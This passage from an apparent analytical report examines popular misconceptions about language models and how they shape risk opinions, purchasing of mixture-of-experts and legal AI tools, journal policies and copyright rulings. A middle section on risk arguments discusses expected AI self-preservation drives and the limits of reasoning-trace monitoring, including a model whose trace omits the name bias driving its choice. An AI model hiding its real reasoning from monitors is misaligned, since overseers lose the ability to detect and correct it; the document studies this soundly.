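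The effect appears robust, but its cause is less clear. Meyers et al. (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining an unrelated phenomenon can also expose the illusion. The drop may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence as well as the discovery of a particular gap in understanding.

Replications have not supported a more ambitious claim, that people take more moderate political positions after trying to explain how a policy works. FORRT's replication record for *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* includes a 2023 study in which people who had explained a policy took more extreme positions. Asking managers to explain how a language model works might show them how little they know, but there is little reason to expect it to moderate their opinions about AI.

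AI explanations can produce a similar illusion. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who read explanations of an AI system's decisions felt they understood the system, but then did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested whether explanations help people notice a specific weakness. The researchers showed either colour or greyscale images to a system that answers questions about pictures. Explanations did not help people recognise the system's limits, and generally made it seem more competent regardless of how well it performed.

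In another older study, published in 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with irrelevant statements about the brain added. The additions made bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts, but not to neuroscientists. Later experiments, including one that Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues published in 2015, reproduced the effect. The evidence is much weaker for a related claim, that a picture of a brain makes an article more convincing. In 2013, Robert Michael and colleagues found almost no effect of pictures across ten experiments.

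In an equivalent test for language models, researchers would add a true but irrelevant sentence about attention heads to a weak explanation of a chatbot's error, then measure whether buyers or auditors found the explanation more convincing. None of the studies described here did this. The neuroscience results make such an effect plausible, particularly for readers who can't tell which details matter.

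### What AI researchers know and what worries them

People who work on AI know more about how language models work, but they disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a misbehaving system. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

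The clusters overlap more than their names suggest. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. These people may well think the risks deserve attention but get too much of it.

Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea from safety research that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among those familiar with it, 29% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew a related concept, scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems that are more capable than people), 15%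 thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving system, compared with 41% of the rest.

The link with judgments of risk was weaker. People who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Familiarity therefore accounts statistically for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (the square of the correlation).

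Even this correlation has several possible causes. Learning about the concept may make people worry, but people who already worry are more likely to read safety research. Working in AI safety could also explain both, since the field attracts concerned people and teaches them the vocabulary. The published averages for safety researchers are all consistent with only seven of them having answered, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The correlation is small enough that a few people who both know the terms and fear the outcome could account for much of it. Only about 10% of those invited replied, which makes it even harder to generalise from the sample.

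Field tried to change people's views by giving each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A better test would be to teach a random half of a larger group what instrumental convergence means, then ask everyone about risk some weeks later.

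### Three arguments from mechanism to risk

Some of Field's respondents reasoned directly from how models work to how dangerous they are. One wrote that language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". People make several arguments of this form in public debate, and three of them depend on folk explanations. No experiment described here measured whether hearing these arguments changes anyone's estimate of catastrophic risk, but we can still check whether their conclusions follow.

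| Premise | Inference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A language model only predicts the next word. | A system that produces one word at a time can't prepare for later ones. | It can't plan, so it can't carry out a harmful plan. |
| A dangerous ability sits in one part of the model. | Removing that part removes the ability and little else. | Developers can find the danger and cut it out. |
| The reasoning trace shows how the model reasons. | Any harmful reasoning will appear in the trace. | Reading the traces is enough to catch a dangerous model. |

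Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that people plan what they are going to say, while a language model just produces one token after another. According to Field, LeCun also considers the probability of an AI catastrophe to be effectively zero, though he has other reasons for this view.

The premise is fair, but the rhymes that Claude Haiku 3.5 prepared in advance show that the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A defender of LeCun's position could reasonably reply that a rhyme is a very small plan, but that changes the question from whether models can plan to how far ahead they can plan, which is something to measure. The proof about invariant subspaces suggests that models can organise much longer pieces of work, at least with suitable software around them.

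The idea of cutting out an ability has some basis in research. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai, Dong and colleagues identified neurons linked to individual facts in BERT, an older language model, and tried using them to update or erase those facts. The idea fails for something as broad as knowledge of chemical weapons, because in ordinary models the parts that matter for a subject are spread out and also serve other subjects.

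The premise could still become true of models trained differently. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) proposes a training method that confines a chosen ability to a chosen region of the network, so that developers can delete that region afterwards. Developers would still have to test whether the deletion removed the ability and what else it removed.

OpenAI is a prominent supporter of reading traces. When it announced o1 in September 2024, it wrote that a hidden reasoning trace allows it to "read the mind" of the model, assuming the trace is faithful and legible. The popular argument is made without this assumption, which holds less well for easy questions than for hard ones. Even an accurate trace may be incomplete, so it doesn't necessarily show everything that influenced the answer. If a model favours one job applicant because of a name but writes only about qualifications, every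 sentence in the trace can be true and a reader will still miss the problem.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommend monitoring models' reasoning traces alongside other safeguards, because monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but will miss some. A safety team that accepts this would investigate an alarming trace but wouldn't take a harmless-looking one as proof that the model had behaved well.

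All three arguments make models seem safer than the evidence justifies, but false explanations can also make them seem more dangerous. Someone who thinks that reasoning is an exhaustive search may expect a model to find every loophole in a company's controls. Someone who thinks of safety training as a removable filter may imagine a complete and hostile agent behind it, and someone who thinks that models look up answers in their training data may expect them to reveal any private document in it. Correcting these beliefs doesn't establish how large the risks are. A model that explores only a few options may still find a loophole, and a model that has memorised very little may still have memorised a sensitive document.

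## Buying decisions: what the explanations lead purchasers to expect

A popular explanation can cost a buyer money if it leads to wrong expectations of a product. "Only the relevant experts run" suggests that a small machine will do. "It looks up the answer" suggests that nobody needs to check the citations, and "it searches until it finds a solution" suggests that more reasoning is worth paying for. None of the studies described here followed a buyer from such a belief to a purchase, so any influence on purchases is inferred. Researchers have instead tested the models and products themselves, and their results show where each expectation would fail.

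### How much memory a mixture-of-experts model needs

NVIDIA's *What Is Mixture of Experts?* says that activating only some of a model's parameters lowers deployment costs. This claim is right about computation but leaves out memory. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, compares the model to "a large team of specialists" in its glossary entry *Mixture of experts*, but adds that expert weights "still consume memory".

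Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers. Its routers choose eight per layer for each token. If they spread the work evenly, any given expert has a 31 in 32 chance of sitting out one token. Over 100 tokens, roughly a paragraph, the expected number of experts used in a layer is:

256 × (1 − (31/32)^100) ≈ 245

Real routing is uneven, and tokens on the same subject tend to share experts, so a paragraph probably uses fewer experts than that. But a longer text can use all of them. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, ran 3.15 million tokens through this model, about 70% of them from coding material, and every expert in every layer processed some. A machine could keep part of the model on disk and load experts as needed, but it would often have to wait for them.

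The memory for the weights is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight to give bytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description of an open model released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, gives 1 trillion and 52 billion for a French competitor. At four bits per parameter, the sizes are:

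| Model | All parameters | Active parameters only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 18 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 500 GB | 26 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 52 GB |

Kimi K3's weights alone need at least five large AI chips with 288 GB of memory each, but a buyer who counted only active parameters would expect the model to fit on one. The weights take up somewhat more than 1,400 GB in practice because the developers kept attention and several other parts at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips, presumably to serve many users quickly and leave room for long inputs.

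Stanciuc writes that Mistral Large 4 activates 52 billion parameters "for each task". That wording could encourage the mistake, because the routers choose again for every token. Stanciuc does report in the same article that a compressed version needs four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips.

Active parameters are a better guide to speed than total parameters. When Jha deleted half of Qwen3.6's experts, the model used less memory but did not generate text faster, because each token still used the same number of experts. Buyers therefore need both figures. They would probably notice a mistake about memory quickly, since a model that doesn't fit will fail to load or run very slowly.

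### Keeping only the experts for one subject

If each expert specialized in a topic, a software company could delete the ones for medicine and poetry and run the rest on a cheaper machine. Researchers call deleting experts "pruning". Jha deleted half the experts in two models, using several methods to choose them, and measured how many of 164 programming problems each model solved at the first attempt.

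| Experts kept | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| Half, by average size of contribution | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| Half, by how much the router used them | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Half, by how specific they were to coding | 20.1% | 64.0% |
| Half, at random | 31.1% | 9.1% |

The first two pruning methods ranked experts using the mostly coding text. The third divided each expert's contribution on that text by its contribution on general text, which makes it the closest of the three to "keep the coding specialists". On Qwen3.6, this method did worse than choosing experts at random. Jha attributes this to the method discarding experts that matter for every kind of text, including those that handle syntax and formatting. This fits the standing committee of heavily used experts that Wang and colleagues described.

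Pruning can therefore work, but a buyer can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another. The best method for Qwen3.6 lost 16.5 percentage points on Gemma. On a second set of programming problems, even the best pruned version of Qwen3.6 fell from 77.2% to 72.8%.

It also got much worse at predicting general conversation. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, rose from 5.2 to 12.0. Vendors and researchers often judge compressed models by perplexity, but it can mislead a buyer. The randomly pruned Qwen3.6 had a better perplexity on code than the full model (4.82 against 5.38) but solved only a third as many problems.

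Jha then asked whether a heavily pruned model fails a problem because it has lost the specific experts that problem needs. With three-quarters of the experts removed, the problems the model failed had depended on the deleted experts only about one percentage point more than the problems it solved. Pruning therefore seems to reduce the model's general capacity.

*Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) also suggests that experts don't specialise by subject. About half the experts could be removed before performance fell below the original level, and the pattern was similar in every group of subjects. But the study used general text to choose which experts to keep, which favours generalists and could hide specialists.

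Some experts matter far more than others. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), deleting three particular experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while deleting three others left it at 8.71. Zhou and colleagues instead pruned neurons inside the experts, keeping the same set for all subjects. With three-quarters of the neurons, the six models retained about 90% to 98% of their average performance, but with half, they retained only 44% to 88%.

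A buyer who checks only a pruned model's biomedical benchmark scores might miss a loss of general ability. In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026) pruned four models using biomedical text. Most methods preserved biomedical performance fairly well until about half the experts were removed, especially in models with many experts, but general abilities declined from the start. GPT-OSS 20B, which has only 32 experts per layer, lost an average of 32.4% of its general performance when an eighth of them were removed.

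GPT-OSS kept 96.9% of its performance on biomedical writing tasks after one of the better methods removed half its experts. But 17.3% of its summaries of research articles contained unsupported statements, up from 10.5% with three-eighths removed. Language models did the grading and agreed with each other only moderately, so the exact rates are uncertain. In one summary by another model, with only a quarter of its experts removed, "ng/ml" became "mg/ml", a millionfold error that two of the three grading models missed.

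For a buyer short of memory, storing each weight with fewer bits is usually safer than pruning. In Jha's tests, the full Qwen3.6 at about three bits per weight took 17.1 GB and solved 77.5% of the second set of problems, while the pruned version at eight bits took 19.75 GB and solved 72.8%. Pruning had an advantage only when fitting the full model in memory would have required fewer than three bits per weight.

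### Does retrieval end fabricated answers?

Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program adds relevant documents to a language model's input. A buyer who thinks of this as lookup may forget that a model still writes the answer. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said the technique "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw research tool.

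In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that tool and two others with more than 200 questions between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on about 33% of questions. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17%, but Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to 62%. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 used alone, so retrieval seemed to help.

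Many of the errors involved real documents. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a case in which the state's supreme court had struck that law down. Westlaw's tool attributed a defendant's position to the court. Even when a search finds the right judgment, the model still has to work out whose position a passage states, which court's ruling prevails and whether the rule still applies.

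Answer length probably accounts for some of the difference in error rates between the products. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219. If every word carried the same risk of error, a 17% rate at 219 words would become about 26% at 350. The questions included false premises and other deliberately difficult cases, so these rates don't show how often a lawyer would encounter an error in ordinary work.

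The products have changed since then. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study did not cover Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August.

A newer independent test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), compared three specialist tools and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions in July 2025. The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%, but the specialist tools averaged six points higher for the quality of their sources. This suggests that a legal database improved the citations more than the accuracy of the answers. ChatGPT could also search the web, so the test did not compare tools with and without retrieval.

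The lawyers in the test worked without generative AI and scored 69% overall, while the AI products scored 74% to 78%. An AI tool can therefore be worth buying even if it makes mistakes. But vendors could withdraw before publication, and according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, the market leaders were all absent. The results provide little evidence about the products that many law firms are most likely to consider.

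Court records give more direct evidence of what people do with these tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. That person may have believed that retrieval prevents errors, or may have been short of time.

The same paper cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Growing use of AI and closer checking by courts could have raised the count, and the tracker doesn't separate tools with retrieval from those without. The rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

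Purchasers who buy a second AI product to check the first may still need a person to review the results. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and tested five models as checkers. GPT-5, working in repeated steps, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer would have to investigate many false alarms. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better.

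### When a longer reasoning trace is worth its price

Providers generally charge for the tokens in a reasoning trace as output. SemiAnalysis lists Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens, so a trace of 10,000 tokens costs 15 cents. The model always writes a trace, and its effort setting is "max" unless the customer chooses "low" or "high".

Whether the extra effort pays depends on how many more answers it gets right:

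cost per extra correct answer = extra tokens × price per token / gain in accuracy

Suppose a model answers 90% of a company's questions correctly at low effort, using 2,000 tokens per question, and 92% at maximum effort, using 10,000. The extra 8,000 tokens cost 12 cents per question, or $6 for each additional correct answer. That could be worth paying to check contracts but not to sort customer emails. The studies of early decisions found that, on an easy question, a model may produce much of its trace after it could already have answered.

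Moonshot AI's published results don help buyers make this calculation, because they all use maximum effort. Buyers also can't compare models by the length of their traces. Stanciuc reports that Mistral Large 4 rivals another open model, GLM-5.3, on an index of coding tasks while using 47% fewer tokens per task.

Some customers evidently don't assume that longer thinking is better. Stanciuc writes that early testers of Mistral Large 4, described only as governments and enterprises, asked for more control over how long it thinks. Mistral responded by adding low and medium settings. This is the vendor's account, and it doesn't give the number of customers or their reasons, which could have been speed, cost or both.

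### What public buyers ask for and how buyers choose

US federal rules put more weight on testing than on explanations of mechanism. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it, in ways that reflect expected real-world results. An agency that can't inspect the model itself can send it questions and examine the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. Under a companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, agencies should test proposed products where feasible and write continued monitoring into contracts.

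Under a further memorandum, M-26-04 (December 2025), agencies buying large language models must ask vendors for documents such as acceptable use policies and model cards, which typically describe a model's training, limits and test scores. An agency can meet these requirements without knowing whether the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialize by topic. The rules don't show what officials believe or how carefully they run the tests.

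Rules for legal work also focus on outputs. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated material, and that Texas has proposed making people who sign filings vouch for their citations. These rules govern how AI is used, but they also affect purchases, because a firm that must check every citation has to include that work in the cost of a tool.

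There is very little evidence on how private buyers choose. Magesh and colleagues cite a survey in which 35% of 384 law firms worked with at least one generative AI provider, but this measures adoption, not the reasons for it. Vals AI writes that many people in the legal industry still think research should be done only with specialist products built on vetted databases. It also reports that the most common request after its first study was to include general-purpose products. This suggests that some of its readers wanted to test that assumption, though Vals AI did not survey them.

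To measure this influence, researchers could give purchasing staff the same product sheet for a mixture-of-experts model, add "only the relevant experts run" to half the copies, and ask everyone to choose a machine to run the model. Comparing how much memory the two groups order would show how much the sentence affects their choice, at least when no engineer checks the order.

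## Policies, laws and court rulings that rest on an account of the mechanism

People who write rules and judgments usually have to give reasons, so their ideas about how models work are easier to trace than those of private buyers. They can use an account of the mechanism in a rule in two different ways.

An account of how language models work can be used to justify a rule that would make sense without it. For example, a university might make students check every citation that a chatbot gives them "because chatbots are just autocomplete". The reason is crude, but chatbots do invent citations, so the rule is just as useful as it would be with a better reason. In other cases, the decision itself depends on the account. If a law exempts any model that "does not store personal data", a company's duties depend on what its model stores, and a mistake about storage leads to the wrong result.

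We can test which role an account plays in a rule by replacing it with a correct account and asking whether the rule would still treat the same cases the same way. The rules and rulings discussed here rely on ideas about storage, prediction and human-like thought, and none of them mentions routers, attention heads or search.

### Four distinctions and six misconceptions

Lin, whose paper appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus, looks for folk explanations in written policies. The analysis starts from four distinctions that people tend to blur:

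- the training objective, and the deployed system with its tools and filters
- the probabilities a model has learned, and any one text drawn from them
- information in the weights, in the current input, and in outside storage
- competence at a task, and agency, which means having beliefs, desires and intentions

A claim counts as a misconception if it ignores one of these distinctions and so can lead to a mistaken inference. The six in the paper are the autocomplete, lookup and removable-filter stories, and the claims that models produce the average of the internet, remember either everything or nothing about their users, and either think like humans or understand nothing.

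The "average of the internet" claim confuses what a model has learned with a typical sample. A model that has learned many unusual styles will still seem bland if the product sets a low temperature and gives it the same cautious instructions for every user. In one of Lin's examples, Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images for an exhibition and chose about 20, so those 20 could be far from average. The same passage also cites a test in which adding search results to GPT-4's input improved its factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%. This shows the value of searching but not how varied the model's own writing can be.

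The taxonomy implies that evaluations should cover the whole system people use. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. A later trial used the same cases but had the doctor and the AI assess each one separately before the AI combined their assessments. Doctors using this workflow scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for doctors with conventional resources. Lin credits the workflow for the improvement. A rule that names only the model would apply equally to both arrangements.

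### Journal policies on AI

Lin applied the taxonomy to the AI policies of the academic publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA), as they stood on April 1, 2026. The last column of the table adds whether a correct account of the mechanism would change the rule.

| Claim in the policy | Lin's objection | Effect of correcting the claim |
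|---|---|---|
| APS: models can write text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" | Ignores search tools and checking | None: authors must still check their claims |
| SAGE and APS: some models have an incomplete picture because their training data ends at a certain date | A product may search newer sources | None, for the same reason |
| SAGE: models "could inadvertently reproduce significant text chunks" | Suggests a lookup table and draws attention away from uncredited paraphrase | Little: authors must still credit sources, including for ideas |
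| APA: the organisation running the AI "will likely have access" to what people enter | Treats all products as handling data in the same way | Could change which tools are safe for confidential material |
| SAGE and APS: models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking" | Treats such thinking as all or nothing | Depends on whether a restriction rests on it |

Most of these claims are justifications for the policies, which call for authors to disclose their use of AI, verify citations and protect confidential material. Lin agrees with those aims.

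The APA's claim comes closest to being the basis for a rule. If a reviewer runs an open model on a laptop with no internet connection and asks it to summarise a confidential manuscript, no outside organisation receives the text. A ban that exists only because providers can see what people enter would have no purpose in that case. A rule against sending manuscripts to any service that keeps them would cover the real risk and still allow the reviewer to use the model on the laptop.

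Claims about what models can do may also determine how a policy classifies tools. According to the abstract of the preprint *Misleading AI guidance in psychological publishing*, oversimplified claims in the same three organisations' policies "anchor distinctions", including one involving "assistive" uses of AI. If authors had to disclose one kind of use but not another, a wrong account of the difference could change what they report.

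This is one author's reading of selected passages, and some of it is uncharitable. Several of the policies' claims are true as written because they use words like "can", "could", "some" and "likely". For example, a model can write plausible nonsense even if a search tool would have helped it. The warning about copied text is also correct for the books that researchers have extracted from open models. Lin worries about what readers will infer from such sentences, but did not test what they infer.

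The objection about human thinking is better founded, although Lin also makes a strong claim about cognition by saying that current models lack human-like understanding. A journal can make authors responsible for their papers without settling whether models have such understanding. A flat statement that models can't match human creative thinking is also hard to defend now that a model has disproved a decades-old conjecture about invariant subspaces.

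The policies seem to have had little effect. Lin cites a 2026 analysis by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu, which found that about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. AI-assisted writing kept rising, with no detectable difference between journals with and without a policy. The Scientist's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use* reports that most articles with signs of AI use did not disclose it, whatever the journal required.

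The low rate of disclosure is the more informative result, because a rule that only asks authors to disclose their use of AI isn't meant to reduce it. The study also had to infer AI use from the articles, and it tested whole policies rather than the explanations in them. But if authors largely ignore the rules, a poor explanation in the preamble probably does little to change how they write. It could still influence editors deciding what to do about a suspicious manuscript.

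### Song lyrics in the weights: GEMA v OpenAI

Whether a model stores the texts it was trained on has mattered more in copyright cases. GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA argued that the parameters of GPT-4 and GPT-4o store the lyrics, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*. OpenAI replied that the models hold no specific texts and only reflect statistical patterns.

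The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled mostly for GEMA on November 11, 2025. According to the headnotes of the ruling, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original work with the model's output from a simple prompt. Memorisation counts as reproduction because the work is physically fixed in the model and people can perceive it indirectly. The law firm CMS notes that the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics exist only as probability values across many parameters.

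The court's test resembles the one researchers use to measure memorisation, and it is reliable only if the chatbot can't search the web for the lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of tokens in the memorised text were often close to 100%. At 99% per token, a model would reproduce a 50-token passage exactly about 61% of the time (0.99^50). As with the Harry Potter book, a model that stores statistical patterns can also store a text. The court's finding concerned nine particular texts, so it didn't need to decide that language models in general are lookup tables.

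Part of the ruling against OpenAI depends on the finding that the model's weights contain copies of the lyrics. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that the lower court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and that the case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. If the higher court decides that the weights contain no copies, the ban on storage would lose its basis. But *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the lower court also treated the chatbot's output as reproduction. That part of the ruling could survive, because anyone can compare the output with the original lyrics without knowing how the model produced it.

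Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court mistook training for copying and stretched "reproduction" to include incidental effects of training. The disagreement is mainly legal, because no measurement can show whether an unintended trace in the weights should count as a copy.

### Photographs and an image generator: Getty v Stability AI

A week before the Munich ruling, an English judge reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image-generating model, Stable Diffusion. According to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and dropped a claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts concerned. The main remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was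 an "infringing copy", which Stability had imported and distributed.

The UK's copyright act defines copying as reproducing a work in any material form, including "storing the work in any medium by electronic means". The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, as a file in the cloud is. But she ruled that it must have contained a copy of the work at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held copied data. Smith found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's photographs, even briefly, so the claim failed.

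That finding rested largely on points both sides accepted. Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs, and the experts on both sides agreed that it does not store its training data. One of those experts, Professor Brox, compared a training dataset of about 220 terabytes with the model's weights, which were 3.44 gigabytes, or roughly 1/64,000 of the size.

The comparison shows that the weights can't store every image, but it doesn't rule out that they store some. One percent of 3.44 gigabytes is about 34 megabytes, enough for almost 700 photographs of 50 kilobytes each. This is only an illustration, because weights don't hold images as separate files. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training images, probably because some images appear in the data many times. There was no evidence that this had happened to any of Getty's copyrighted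 photographs, but it had apparently happened to Getty's watermark. JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* attributes the frequent watermarks in images from early versions to memorisation.

The decision therefore rested on the account of the mechanism. On the judge's reading of the law, proof that the weights had memorised one Getty photograph might have changed the result for that photograph. This also makes the two rulings easier to reconcile, because the Munich court had evidence that simple prompts could retrieve nine texts, while the claimant in London did not allege storage at all. The cases also concerned different kinds of model and different statutes, so neither ruling shows how the other court would have decided the same facts.

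The English ruling may be overturned on appeal. In December 2025, the same judge gave Getty permission to appeal in a short High Court decision, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, and called the issue "a pure question of law". According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the appeal was due to reach the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Getty argues that a model is an infringing copy if making it involved infringement, whatever the finished weights contain. If the appeal judges agree, courts would no longer need an account of what a model stores to decide such claims.

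### Training copies and fair use

In the US case Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, a defence that weighs the purpose of copying and its effect on the market, among other things. He assumed in the authors' favour that the trained models retained compressed copies of their books, so proof that the models stored no copies would not have changed the result.

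The model's outputs mattered more to the ruling. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, and Alsup wrote that such outputs would have made it a different case. He also compared the model to a reader who wants to become a writer. The analogy is a loose account of the mechanism, since few readers can recite most of a novel, but it helped explain why he found the use transformative.

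Anthropic lost on another point, its collection of pirated books. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, puts the number at over seven million and the company's later settlement at $1.5 billion. The books were ordinary files in a digital library, so finding them required no theory of neural networks. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed the finding on training in that case.

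In a second Munich case, the court addressed training copies separately from storage in the weights. GEMA sued Suno, which makes a music generator, over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The order in LG München I (2026) bans Suno from copying the works in the United States to train a music model, among other things. A company makes those copies before and during training, so the ban holds even if none of the music remains in the finished model.

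Other parts of the ruling may depend on whether the AI stores the songs, which Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026) describes as a central question. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted using some of them, including "Forever Young", during development. As of that report, dated July 31, the Suno ruling was not final and the OpenAI case was still under appeal.

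### Definitions, thresholds and testimony

A statute can rest on an assumption about how language models work before any case reaches court. German law, following an EU directive, allows people to copy works for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis to extract information such as patterns, trends and correlations. This definition rests on the assumption that the analysis produces information about the works but does not retain the works themselves.

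Memorisation doesn't fit this assumption. Förster (2026), a law professor, separates the phases of the process in slides about the OpenAI ruling. The exception covers copies made to assemble the training data, and those copies were not in dispute. The court did not extend the exception to lyrics that remained in the model, because, as Mondaq explains, they no longer served any analytical purpose.

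Suppose a developer lawfully copies 1,000 songs into a dataset, and the model memorises three of them. On the Munich court's reading, the exception covers the dataset but not the three songs in the weights. The developer may not know which three until someone tests the model. The decision rests on whether the model memorised particular songs, and a general statement that "models only learn patterns" can't establish that without a test.

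The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on a different assumption, that more computation in training produces a more capable model. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore extra duties, if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. But a model's abilities also depend on what happens after training. An outside program like Tree of Thoughts could make a model below the threshold more capable than some models above it.

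The threshold decides which developers face the presumption, so an error in the assumption could cause models to be misclassified. Such mistakes can be corrected without first rewriting the law, because the Act lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold and lets developers argue that a model above it doesn't have such capabilities.

Lin cites the generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as an example of official guidance that describes the system more accurately. The profile distinguishes pretrained, adapted and deployed systems, and recommends that organisations document fine-tuning and retrieval and monitor products after release. An insurer that followed it would have a record of the fine-tuning that might have weakened its model's safety behaviour.

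Politicians and witnesses also base arguments on what a model is. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature". The phrase was reassuring, but at the same hearing he proposed licences for models above a certain level of capability. That proposal doesn't depend on whether a model is a tool or a creature, because a tool can be dangerous enough to need a licence.

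In July 2025, President Donald Trump compared AI training to a person gaining knowledge from a book, and argued that developers couldn't be expected to pay for everything their models learn from. The comparison is weak for works that a model can reproduce almost in full. Trump also argued that China doesn't make its developers pay, a reason unrelated to how models work. These statements show how public figures use such comparisons, but not whether they changed any lawmaker's vote.

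### Rules about outputs and duties

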